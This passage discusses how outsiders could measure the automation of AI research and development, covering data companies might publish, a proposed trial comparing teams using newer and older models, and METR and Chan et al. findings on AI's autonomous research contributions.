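Cunningham and colleagues list three things they would most like AI companies to publish. The first is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company. Outsiders could estimate this much more accurately if they knew how much compute went into training each model since 2024. The second is how each company divides its research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. The third is a direct measure of what AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

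Companies could also measure the effect of a better model by giving some teams the newest model and others an older one, with the same budget for experiments, and comparing how much each team improved a test model. Since everyone would still have AI, researchers would have less reason to refuse to take part than they did in METR's second trial. The two models should ideally be several points apart. With a gap of eight points, teams with the newer model would be twice as productive if the 9 per cent estimate is right, and more than three times as productive if the loop is at the 15 per cent threshold. A trial could detect that difference much more easily than the effect of a single point.

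Such a trial would leave out work that AI does without a human team. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want to know how well AI systems perform alone on real problems in training language models, and how the results change as a company spends more on AI, on people or on both. METR reported that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

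*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes other measures, including how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes to computers rather than people. If AI were taking over research, researchers should spend less time writing code and running tests, and more time choosing problems and checking AI's work. If they spent nearly all their time checking, human review would be limiting the pace of research, and a better model might add little until it could check its own work reliably.

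Some of the missing numbers already exist. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw evidence it could not publish, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's concern about helping rivals should weaken as the information gets older. If Anthropic released the 2026 figures a year late, outsiders could at least calculate whether the loop had been above or below the threshold.
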